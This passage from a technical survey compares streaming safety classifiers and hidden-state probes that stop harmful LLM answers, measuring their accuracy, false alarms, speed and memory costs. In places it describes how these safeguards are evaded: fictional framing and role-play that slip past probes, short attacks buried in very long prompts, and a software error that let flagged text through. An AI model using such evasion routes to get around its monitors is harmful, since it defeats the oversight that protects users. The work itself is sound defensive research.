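With a threshold of 0.80, a one-token trigger fires at "dogs", so the user sees only "Many owners poison their". The smoothed trigger's score peaks at 0.74, so the sentence finishes.

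The price is a delay when the harm is real. If the sentence had turned into advice on poisoning and the sixth token had scored 0.95, the average would have reached 0.83 there, so the smoothed trigger would have fired one token after the simple one. Longer windows delay it more. Cunningham and colleagues used 16 tokens when training their probe. After a run of scores near zero, a 16-token average needs 14 tokens at 0.95 to pass 0.80. (They average the raw scores before converting them to probabilities, and in use they replace the window with a running average that needs only one stored number.)

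Smoothing helps only if the suspicious stretch is short compared with the window. If the model had put "by accident" at the end of a long sentence, the average could have passed 0.80 before the harmless meaning became clear.

SCM's rule counts flags instead of averaging scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags four tokens in this sentence, so it doesn't cut off the answer when k = 5. But the count never goes down. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens at random, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens gets ten flags on average and has a better than even chance of being cut off when k = 10. A rule that discards old flags is better for long answers.

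### Checking whole sentences

A guard that waits for the end of a sentence doesn't have to classify incomplete text such as "Many owners poison their". *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a guard from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A buffer collects tokens until punctuation ends a chunk, typically after about ten tokens. The guard then checks the prompt and everything written so far while the target model writes the next chunk. The user sees each chunk only after it passes.

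SentGuard's training data, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Each has a label for its current state (safe, uncertain or unsafe) and notes on the kind of response, the level of risk and the category of harm. The researchers cut off harmful answers at many points around the first unsafe sentence to teach the model where an answer becomes unsafe. They trained it first on complete conversations, then on a mixture of complete and partial ones.

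Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 69.6% and 9.3%. One of the five sets is StreamSafe's test split, which favours SentGuard. On the other four, SentGuard caught 91% of harmful answers within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 78%, with nearly equal false-alarm rates of about 8%.

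Most of SentGuard's advantage on WildGuardTest comes from training on partial answers. A token-level guard could be trained the same way, so these results don't show that sentences are a better unit than tokens. Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete answers only and ran it sentence by sentence. It caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences, while the full SentGuard caught 89%. The whole-text version of Qwen3Guard reached 71% on the same test. Model size hardly mattered, as versions built on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters all caught about 90% of StreamSafe's harmful answers within two sentences.

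SentGuard's early detection figures have the same weakness as SCM's, because they count any alarm on a harmful answer as a success, even one that comes before the harm. By this measure, SentGuard needed between 5% and 27% of an answer's tokens, depending on the test set. Its low rate of false alarms on harmless answers is some evidence that it is not just reacting to the topic.

Sentence checking also depends on punctuation. Computer code, tables and lists may run for many lines without a full stop, and an attacker could ask for text without any. An operator can deal with this by setting a maximum chunk length.

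### Looking ahead before stopping

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the token-level guard but adds a second check before stopping an answer. The guard is the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. When it flags a token, a second copy of the model with a small set of added weights predicts how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the example above, where an answer about household dangers includes a sentence beginning "Many owners poison their dogs", the second copy might predict that the sentence will continue as a warning.

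To train the verifier, the researchers cut answers off at random points and used GPT-4o to summarize the likely continuation and explain whether the text was safe. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find predictions that didn't fit the real continuation, and removed those examples.

Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal and attack success instead of F1. With GPT-4o as the target model, the small guard alone blocked 28.4% of sensitive but harmless requests, averaged over four test sets, while FreoStream blocked 7.2%. Removing only the look-ahead step brought the rate back to 28.7%, so that step accounts for the whole improvement. Including the step raised the average attack success rate only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%.

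FreoStream also lowers the ASR from the small guard's 17.2%, by training the guard further. It attributes the reduction to a method that keeps only the "safety-aligned" part of what the guard learns from the reasoning examples. Let g be the gradient, or direction of change, from ordinary safety labels. In the published equations, the method projects the reasoning gradient onto g, which yields c·g for some number c, and adds this to g. The result, (1 + c)·g, points in the same direction as g, so the reasoning examples can change the size of a training step but not its direction. The gain therefore probably comes from the extra safety labels, which a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream supplied.

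The verifier may generate up to 1,024 tokens of its own before it returns a verdict, and the target model keeps generating the answer in the meantime. Unless the operator holds text back, the user could read much of a harmful answer during that time. FreoStream cannot stop an answer earlier than the guard that triggers it, or catch anything that guard misses.

### Doing without token labels

Fang and colleagues argue that the hidden states of a classifier trained on complete texts already encode the risk at each token, so labelling tokens is unnecessary. NExT-Guard extracts that signal with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

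The method takes a set of texts, each labeled safe or unsafe, and records the highest value each feature reaches in each text. It scores each feature by the difference between its average in unsafe texts and its average in safe texts, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. The 32 features with the highest scores become the detector. At each token, the guard multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds the results, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. Adapting the guard to a new policy requires choosing new features but not retraining it.

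The best evidence for NExT-Guard comes from the 300 annotated answers, where it stopped much closer to the human-marked start of harm than SCM or Qwen3Guard-Stream did.

The F1 results are less convincing than they look. NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 on three sets of prompts, while its parent, the 8-billion-parameter whole-text Qwen3Guard, averaged 84.4. But the parent's scores are within about a point of those the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives for loose mode. The report's strict-mode scores on the same sets average 92.3, so using strict mode would have more than closed the gap.

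On answers, NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 across three test sets, while the best token-trained guard averaged 77.0. The whole lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no other guard scored above 64. On the other two sets, NExT-Guard averaged about 82, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream at about 84. Fang and colleagues used examples from public safety benchmarks to choose NExT-Guard's features, so the features may reflect SafeRLHF's way of labelling.

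The table compares the guards on the two answer sets with the most consistent scores between papers. The SentGuard score comes from Yu and colleagues, and the others come from Fang and colleagues. A dash means neither group measured that score.

| Guard | Training labels | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | How early it detects harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM (7B) | Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences | 83.4 | 80.4 | After 18% of the answer on average, on FineHarm |
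| Kelp | Expects harmless text first, then harmful | 84.1 | 81.5 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | Token labels derived from whole-answer labels | 84.2 | 81.1 | 69.6% of harmful answers within two sentences |
| SentGuard (4B) | Partial answers cut at sentence ends | 81.2 | – | 90.5% within two sentences |
| FreoStream (0.6B) | Token labels from a larger guard, plus predicted continuations | – | – | No earlier than its base guard |
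| NExT-Guard (8B) | Whole texts only | 81.2 | 82.9 | Close to the human-marked start of harm |

The five guards with a BeaverTails score are within three points of each other, so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them. They differ more in when they stop an answer and how often they interrupt a harmless one.

### What developers disclose about deployed classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues describe the classifier system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads every exchange as the model writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate could be lower.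 The figure doesn't measure how many harmful answers it missed.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. The OpenAI documentation that Cunningham and colleagues quote describes the first as a "fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether content relates to biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it. The first stage flags biology content regardless of intent, so an attacker has to hide the subject itself, but the second classifier also has to process every harmless biology question.

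Developers withhold some of the details an outsider would need to check these systems. Sharma and colleagues say they did so for security reasons. The published false-alarm rates are also hard to compare with those of the open guards. Anthropic's 0.05% is for classifiers that look only for help with a few kinds of weapon, in traffic that almost never involves them. SentGuard's 7.41% is for eight categories of harm, on test sets that include harmless answers chosen because they resemble harmful ones. SentGuard's rate would probably be far lower on ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's would probably be far higher on harmless questions about toxins.

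## Reading safety signals from computation already done

A separate guard model has to process every token of an answer, even though the target model already processed the same text to write it. A probe, such as SafeSpec's safety head, avoids this duplication by running a very small classifier on the hidden states the target has already computed.

The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function:

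p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b).

The probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ joins the hidden states from every layer into one list. Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for such a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

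Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Ordinary training would therefore raise its scores during the harmless openings of harmful exchanges, as it would for a streaming guard.

To keep a single high score from ending a legitimate answer, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on logits averaged over 16 tokens, the smoothing mentioned in the previous section:

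z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it each have −4, the average of all sixteen is −3.25. This gives a probability of harm of about 4%, while the last token alone would have given more than 99.9%.

For harmless openings, they use a softmax-weighted loss. It adds up the binary cross-entropy at every position, but gives more weight to positions with higher scores:

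loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The temperature τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose a harmful answer has an innocent first half with averaged logits of −4 and a harmful second half with averaged logits of 4. Each token in the second half gets about 3,000 times the weight of a token in the first, so the low scores in the first half add almost nothing to the loss. If the averaged logits were −4 throughout, all the weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4, so the probe can't avoid a high loss by scoring every token low.

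When an answer is harmless, the softmax gives most of the weight to any confident false alarm. This suits a system in which one alarm blocks everything that follows. The cumulative maximum used for Anthropic's earlier classifier has a similar effect, but the softmax spreads the learning signal over all the high-scoring tokens.

The researchers trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, written by people who had not contributed training data. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Probes trained with neither change let through the most attacks, those with one change let through fewer, and those with both let through the fewest.

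Attacks succeeded against the full probe about 1.4% of the time, and versions that used fewer layers always did worse. The full probe beat a small external classifier and almost matched one tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The 1.4% figure may also understate how often attacks succeed, because an attack counted as stopped even if the alarm came after the harmful part of the answer.

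### Adding an external classifier

Combining the probe and the Haiku classifier through a weighted average of their logits stopped more attacks than either did alone. With this average, a strong sign of harm from one can outweigh a weak sign of safety from the other. The combination also beat one made from the two external classifiers, which takes more compute to run.

Combining the probe with an external classifier seems to help because they make different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did, even though the probe was trained on another text classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which would normally exaggerate the gain, but this probably made little difference because equal weights worked almost as well. The production system gives the probe a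 weight of 0.55 and the external classifier 0.45, but it runs the external classifier only on exchanges that the probe passes on to it.

### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a short attack surrounded by harmless text. If 100 tokens score 5 and another 900,000 score −2, the attack changes the average by less than 0.001. This matters for models that accept entire code repositories as input.

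Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several ways of combining token scores. They used requests for help with cyberattacks and took the hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attention probe first passes each token's hidden state through a small network, which produces a vector yⱼ. It then scores the prompt with several heads, each with a learned query vector q and value vector v. One head's score is

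Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ),

and the probe adds up the scores of all its heads. The query vector determines how much each token counts, so relevant tokens can dominate. But when a prompt has hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens, even tiny weights add up.

The MultiMax probe replaces each head's weighted average with its single highest token score, maxⱼ(v · yⱼ). Extra harmless text can't dilute this score, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. A third design, the rolling attention probe, takes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

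The table shows results for long prompts. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Every probe except the marked one was trained only on shorter prompts.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
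| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The paper says that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in these figures they instead miss too many harmful prompts. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for further experiments, and their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They tested the probes only on prompts, so the results don't show how quickly any of these designs would catch a harmful answer.

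### Turning the draft head into a classifier

Many servers already run a draft head, which processes the whole text to predict the next few tokens. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, turn this head into a classifier without changing its weights. Their method has five steps:

1. The server waits until the target model has verified the latest draft. By then the draft head has stored keys and values, the attention mechanism's record of each earlier token.
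2. To draft a token, the head would normally combine the target's latest hidden state with the embedding of the newest token, the list of numbers that represents it. The probe substitutes a learned list of numbers called a soft prompt, which doesn't correspond to any word.
3. The head runs once, using the stored keys and values to take in the whole text. In versions with two or five soft prompts, the head's output goes back in with the next one.
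4. A linear layer turns the final output into a probability.
5. The server discards the extra positions, so later drafts and the acceptance rate stay the same.

Training adjusts only the soft prompts and the linear layer. With one soft prompt on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, that is 8,192 parameters. Exact verification cancels a draft model's caution, but it doesn't affect this signal, which never passes through the acceptance rule. Several classifiers can share the same stored keys and values, each with its own soft prompts. The paper ranks the methods by computation and doesn't time them on a server.

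A toy experiment shows why access to every position can matter. The researchers inserted a document containing personal information into half of a set of long texts, then trained three probes on 1,000 examples to detect these documents. On 100 test examples, a probe that used one averaged hidden state classified 72% correctly, while MultiMax and Speculative Probing classified all of them correctly. A perfect score on 100 examples is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. The other texts had no inserted document, so the probes may also have learned to detect an abrupt change of document.

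For the safety test, which was harder, Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on 10,000 prompts in several languages and tested them on 500 others, half of them unsafe. The table gives accuracy, and the ranges for Speculative Probing cover results with one, two and five soft prompts.

| Target model | Last-token probe | MultiMax | Speculative Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 80.5% | 74.5–76.2% |
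| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.1% | 80.5% | 76.2–78.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.0% | 77.8% | 76.2–78.2% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, with an EAGLE-3 head | 65.2% | 67.0% | 64.2–65.8% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 74.5% on the same prompts and Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 67.3%. The Qwen3.5 results match or beat both guards, but the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules, while the guards had no training on this dataset. With 500 test prompts, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

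According to the introduction, probes on either type of draft head match or beat the guards, but the EAGLE-3 results fall below both guards. The draft head may not be the cause, since the other two probes don't use it and also did badly on MiniCPM. A separate task, recognising whether a chain of reasoning explored several possibilities, gives better evidence against the EAGLE-3 head. On that task, Speculative Probing reached at most 66.5% on MiniCPM, compared with 78.5% for MultiMax.

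Speculative Probing did better than MultiMax when the test data changed. When probes trained on Qwen3.5-9B were run on prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, MultiMax dropped from 80.5% to 69.0%, while Speculative Probing with two soft prompts scored 79.0%, about the same as before. This comparison covers only one model and one new dataset, but it is more useful to an operator than a test on the original data, because the operator's users won't write prompts like those in the training set.

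The safety task is to detect whether a user's prompt is unsafe, so it doesn't show that Speculative Probing can catch a harmful answer while it is being generated. The mechanism could run after every verified draft, but a probe trained only on complete text might raise false alarms on unfinished answers, as the ordinary classifiers in the previous section did.

### Scoring inside the serving engine

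A probe can slow a server down even when it needs little computation. Serving engines process many users' requests together, and waiting to copy a risk score off the graphics processor can delay the whole batch. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running a probe inside SGLang, a widely used serving engine, and delivering its scores without pausing generation.

PGuard takes hidden states from three layers and combines them at each token, using a learned gate to weight each layer. Small classifiers then score 29 categories of harm, each with its own threshold, so an operator can be stricter about weapons than about insults. PGuard has three versions. The simplest scores each token's combined state separately. The second keeps running averages of earlier states, with short or long memories. The third uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a compact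 summary of the text at every token.

To save time, PGuard can report a score every ten tokens instead of every token. The versions with memory still update at every token, so the text between scores counts towards the next one, and the added delay is at most nine tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, this and other engine changes cut the running-average version's throughput loss from 4.62% to 1.99%.

Lin and colleagues report that PGuard flagged 86.3% of the unsafe answers it detected within the first 10% of the answer, and 92.3% within the first 20%. The analysis scored every token instead of every tenth token and, like the figures for SCM and SentGuard, counted alarms that came before the harm.

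The versions with memory gave steadier scores. Among answers flagged by the running-average version, about 93% had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a risk score above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the version without memory. Steady scores make automatic stopping safer, but a score can stay high after the text has become harmless, because the memory fades slowly.

Across eight sets of answers, PGuard's GRU version on Qwen3.5-9B had an average F1 of 86.0, compared with 79.5 for the version without memory, 83.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 86.6 for the whole-text Qwen3Guard. However, PGuard's versions wrongly flagged 4.2% to 7.1% of harmless answers to questions that sound dangerous, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.45%.

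The same tests cast doubt on the lead that Fang and colleagues reported for NExT-Guard on SafeRLHF. Lin and colleagues measured 93.0 there for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 80.0 for NExT-Guard, although they had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold themselves.

### Choosing a layer and keeping the probe current

The best layers differ between models. PGuard's gate selected layers 20, 24 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B, but later ones in the 122-billion-parameter version. Anthropic uses every layer, which avoids the choice and gave the best results in its tests. A team that can extract only one layer should compare several on its own data, starting near the middle.

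Pooling all the text into one state is adequate for short prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' safety test, where most prompts had fewer than 50 tokens, the last-token probe trailed the best alternative by only three to seven points on the Qwen3.5 models. Long documents need a probe that can pick out individual positions. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe's design mattered about 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random starting points for training.

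A probe depends on the version of the target model it was trained on, because an update can change what each number in the hidden state encodes. With PGuard, developers have to select layers and train again for every new model, even one from the same family. Speculative Probing also depends on the draft head, so replacing that head to speed up generation could break the safety check. The team can reuse the labelled examples, but has to run them through the new model, retrain the probe and reset its thresholds before release.

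### Whether a probe shares the target's blind spots

A probe can use only what the target's hidden states encode. If a disguise keeps those states from encoding that a request is harmful, the probe may miss the attack for the same reason that the target complies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest deep role-play and fictional framing as possible examples of such disguises.

A model's hidden states may contain a signal of harm even when a jailbreak succeeds. In one PGuard test, the same Qwen model answered the jailbreak prompts and supplied the hidden states for the probe. The reported percentages fit the probe detecting 19 of 22 harmful answers, which is a very small sample. An external guard that reasons before giving a verdict had the same detection rate.

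Kramár and colleagues compared the rolling attention probe, which reads hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with asking the same model directly whether a prompt was harmful. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the model (2.4% against 8.7%) but more cyberattack requests rewritten as stories (42.5% against 20.7%). The model therefore detected many of the disguised requests that the probe missed. Either the probe failed to use information in the hidden states, or the model computed that a request was harmful only when asked.

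Poor training data can also give a probe blind spots that the target model doesn't have. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained simple probes on the last token's hidden state to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. A probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the requests in one of those sets.

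The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the questions but kept the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about making bread. The probes still labelled most of the new questions malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless questions, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes had largely learned how harmful questions in the training data were phrased. They also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which suggests that they reacted to individual words.

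These probes learned from data in which style alone nearly separated the two classes, and a simple word-counting classifier did almost as well. The results are strong evidence against training a probe that way, but they don't show that hidden states lack information about harm. Kramár and colleagues' training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and their rolling attention probe flagged only 6.7% of such questions in testing. A team should include similar harmless examples for every subject it wants to block, and test the probe on datasets that supplied none of its training examples.

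An external classifier can catch some of what the probe misses, but only if it also runs on text the probe doesn't flag. In the small PGuard test, Lin and colleagues sent only flagged items to the external guard to be checked again. This appears to have removed two false alarms, but the three harmful answers that PGuard had missed never reached the external guard. An operator who uses this arrangement should also send the external guard a random sample of unflagged answers, to estimate how many attacks the probe is missing.

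## Working out the cost in speed and wrongly refused requests

A safety check takes computing time and memory, and it sometimes refuses people who asked for nothing harmful. An operator can put these costs into a budget with five entries, and measure each one with the check on and off, using the same hardware and the same requests:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and the start of the answer. Any check that reads the prompt first adds to it.
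- Time per token is the average gap between tokens after that.
- Extra memory includes the weights of any added model and the working data it keeps for each user.
- Text held back is the number of tokens the model has written but the user can't see yet.
- Over-refusal is counted as a share of legitimate requests.

The first two entries add up to the total wait. Suppose a model takes 500 milliseconds to start and 30 milliseconds for each later token. In tests, *PGuard*, the probe built into a serving engine, increased time to first token by at most 3.56% and time per token by at most 3.07%. On a 512-token answer, these increases would add 18 milliseconds at the start and about half a second over the following 15 seconds, and few users would notice either delay.

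The operator also needs to know the throughput, the total number of tokens the server produces per second for all users, because this determines how many processors to buy.

### Why disagreement slows speculative decoding

A check can slow a server without doing much computation if it makes the target model reject more of the draft model's tokens. Let a be the acceptance rate and g the number of drafted tokens, and assume that each token has the same independent chance of acceptance. A pass of the target model always yields one token. The first drafted token adds another with probability a, the second with probability a² (because both must pass), and so on up to a^g. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

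1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With four drafted tokens, an acceptance rate of 0.8 gives 3.4 tokens per pass, and a rate of 0.5 gives 1.9. A check that lowered the rate from 0.8 to 0.5 would therefore reduce the tokens per pass by 42%. A check that left the acceptance rate alone but made every pass take 5% longer would reduce generation speed by only about 5%.

Drafting also takes time. If the draft model takes a tenth as long to draft a token as the target model takes for one pass, a round with four drafted tokens takes as long as 1.4 target passes. The speed-up is then 2.4 at the higher acceptance rate and 1.4 at the lower one. Shorter drafts recover a little of the lost speed because fewer drafted tokens are wasted. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, drafting two tokens instead of four raises the speed-up from 1.38 to 1.46.

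The speed a defence loses to rejected draft tokens depends on how long it steers the answer. SafeDecoding changes the probabilities of only the first two tokens, so rejections there barely slow a 500-token answer. SSD steers throughout, but it mixes the draft model's probabilities into the distribution that checks the draft, which brings the two closer together. A probe doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't affect the acceptance rate.

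### Measured speeds in the same units

Some papers report time per token relative to the undefended model (lower is better), and others report speed (higher is better). One is the inverse of the other, so the table gives both. The SSD figures and the first SafeDecoding row come from Wang and colleagues. The Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-70B figures come from the SafeSpec tests by Xu and colleagues, and the last row comes from *PGuard*.

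| Method | Target model | Time (undefended = 1) | Speed (undefended = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Vicuna-7B | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| SSD | Llama2-7B | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| SSD | Llama2-13B | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| SafeDecoding | The same three models | 1.02–1.07 | 0.93–0.98 |
| SafeDecoding | Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| SecDecoding | Qwen3-32B | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| SafeSpec | Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 2.06 |
| SafeDecoding | DeepSeek-70B | 1.28 | 0.78 |
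| SecDecoding | DeepSeek-70B | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| SafeSpec | DeepSeek-70B | 0.57 | 1.76 |
| PGuard | Three Qwen3.5 models, 9B to 122B | 0.99–1.03 | 0.97–1.01 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because SafeDecoding alone slowed generation by 2% to 7% in one set of tests and by 22% to 28% in the other. Its steering ends after two tokens, so it should add almost no time to the long answers of a reasoning model. One possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues measured total inference time, which makes a defence look slow if it leads the model to write longer answers. Their version may also have kept the expert model running after the steering ended. The same doubt applies to SecDecoding, whose steering fades out after about 320 tokens at most.

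The requests differed too. Wang and colleagues timed 50 prompts, 30 of which were attacks, while Xu and colleagues used only harmless mathematics and science questions.

Both groups also compared their methods with a target model that generates one token at a time. For an operator who already uses speculative decoding, that is the more relevant baseline, because installing a defence would mean giving up its speed. On Qwen3-32B, ordinary speculative decoding ran at 1.38 times the undefended speed, and SpecReason, the method that SafeSpec builds on, ran at 2.14 times. SafeSpec's safety features therefore reduce SpecReason's speed by about 4%, and SafeSpec's advantage over ordinary speculative decoding comes from SpecReason's looser rule for accepting drafted steps.

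That looser rule may make answers worse. The DeepSeek model scored 98% on GSM8K's school word problems with no defence and 90% with either SpecReason or SafeSpec. Part of the drop could be chance, because the model scored 94% with exact speculative decoding, which shouldn't affect accuracy.

Small differences in speed can also be due to chance. In one test, a model generated tokens 0.93% faster with PGuard than without it, even though PGuard only adds computation. A gap of one percentage point between two versions of a probe is therefore no reason to prefer either.

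#### SafeSpec slows down under attack

SafeSpec runs at 2.06 times the undefended speed on harmless requests, which almost never trigger a rollback. Xu and colleagues counted 0.04 rollbacks per harmless request on Qwen3-32B. On XSTest there were 0.32 rollbacks per request, and the speed fell to 1.83 times the undefended speed. On jailbreak prompts there were 3.81 per request, and the speed fell to 0.87 times.

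Estimating the speed on mixed traffic requires averaging the times instead of the speeds. If 1% of requests are jailbreaks and all requests would take equally long without a defence, the average time is 0.99/2.06 + 0.01/0.87 = 0.492, which is a speed of 2.03. With 10% jailbreaks, the speed is 1.81. SafeSpec would be slower than the undefended model only if attacks made up more than three-quarters of the traffic. But each attack takes 2.4 times as long as a harmless request, so an operator should leave some spare capacity for a sudden increase in attacks.

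### Overhead depends on the load

*PGuard* gives the most detailed timings of any defence here, although its developer measured them. Lin and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with eight requests at a time, prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and answers of 512 tokens. They alternated runs with and without the probe on the same machine.

On the 9-billion-parameter model, the version with a gated recurrent unit lowered throughput by 1.3% to 1.6%. In a separate test that ran the processor at its limit, what appears to be the same version added 3.6% overhead to serving. A lightly loaded server can absorb some of the extra work in its idle time, so operators who plan to run their servers near capacity should measure overhead at that load.

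Much of the overhead came from waiting rather than arithmetic. For the recurrent version on the same model, copying the risk scores in the background cut the throughput loss from 2.94% to 1.16%. A team that adds a small probe and sees a large slowdown should check whether the server is stopping to wait for the score.

A separate guard model costs much more. In the full-load test, serving a second large model raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the target model alone.

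### Memory

The added weights take two bytes per parameter at the usual 16-bit precision. SafeDecoding's expert for a 70-billion-parameter target would take about 140 gigabytes, unless the server can share the target's weights between the two models and store only the small set that LoRA adds. SecDecoding's pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models takes about 6 gigabytes, and a 4-billion-parameter guard such as SentGuard takes about 8. SSD's TinyLlama takes 2.2 gigabytes and also serves as the draft model. Even on the DeepSeek model, SafeSpec's safety head has only 33 million parameters and takes about 66 megabytes.

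Besides its weights, every added language model needs memory for its own record of each conversation, and this memory grows with the number of users and the length of their chats. Probes also need temporary working memory. On the 9-billion-parameter model, PGuard's running-average version has 0.41 gibibytes of weights but needs up to 2.69 gibibytes of temporary space.

The memory a checker uses can reduce the number of users a server can handle. In the PGuard tests, the serving engine reserved 90% of the processor's memory with the simplest version and 80% with the two that keep a running state, presumably to leave room for them. The undefended model ran under the same limits, so the published slowdowns don't include any capacity lost this way. The smaller allowance probably made no difference with eight requests at a time, but it could on a crowded server.

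### The wait before text appears

Holding text back until a guard has checked it delays the answer. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay for SentGuard, which checks about ten tokens at a time. They replayed answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks and assumed each check took 36 milliseconds.

If the target model waits for every check, the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds to the answer. If it writes the next chunk during each check, only the last check adds to the total, and the delay drops to 36 milliseconds. This works as long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes ten tokens in 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls about 5 milliseconds further behind with each chunk and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

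These figures describe when the answer ends, but the user notices the delay at the start more, because nothing appears until the guard has passed the first chunk. At 20 tokens per second, the nine tokens after the first take 450 milliseconds, so with the check, the first words appear almost half a second late. CARE, the rollback method that hides the latest 40 tokens, would make the user wait about two seconds at that speed. The simulation also assumes that every check takes the same time, but a busy guard or a long conversation could slow some checks down.

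Stopping harmful answers early saves some computation, but not enough to offset the computation the guard uses. SentGuard saved between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test set. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, the average saving is less than half a token per request.

A system that shows text before checking it has no such delay, but the user sees some harmful text before the answer stops. The operator should count how many tokens get through after the guard flags an answer. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues received a report of what looked like a jailbreak that could defeat the whole system. The classifier had flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through.

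### How false alarms add up

Frequent checks multiply false alarms, as they did for SafeSpec's safety head. If each check has an independent false-alarm rate f, the chance that n checks wrongly stop a harmless answer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A guard that raises a false alarm on 0.01% of its checks cuts off about 5% of harmless 500-token answers if it checks every token. Checking every 20 tokens reduces the number of checks to 25 and the share of answers cut off to 0.25%. To wrongly stop only one answer in 2,000, a guard that checks every token would need a false-alarm rate of one per million checks.

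In SentGuard's tests, Yu and colleagues took guards built to judge complete answers and ran them after every sentence. On harmless answers from StreamSafe, the whole-text Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, another open guard, each raised at least one false alarm in 45% of answers, and Llama Guard 3 did so in 59%. On complete answers from the same set, all three had F1 scores above 91. The false alarms come partly from repeated checking and partly from the guards' lack of training on unfinished text.

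#### Real checks are correlated

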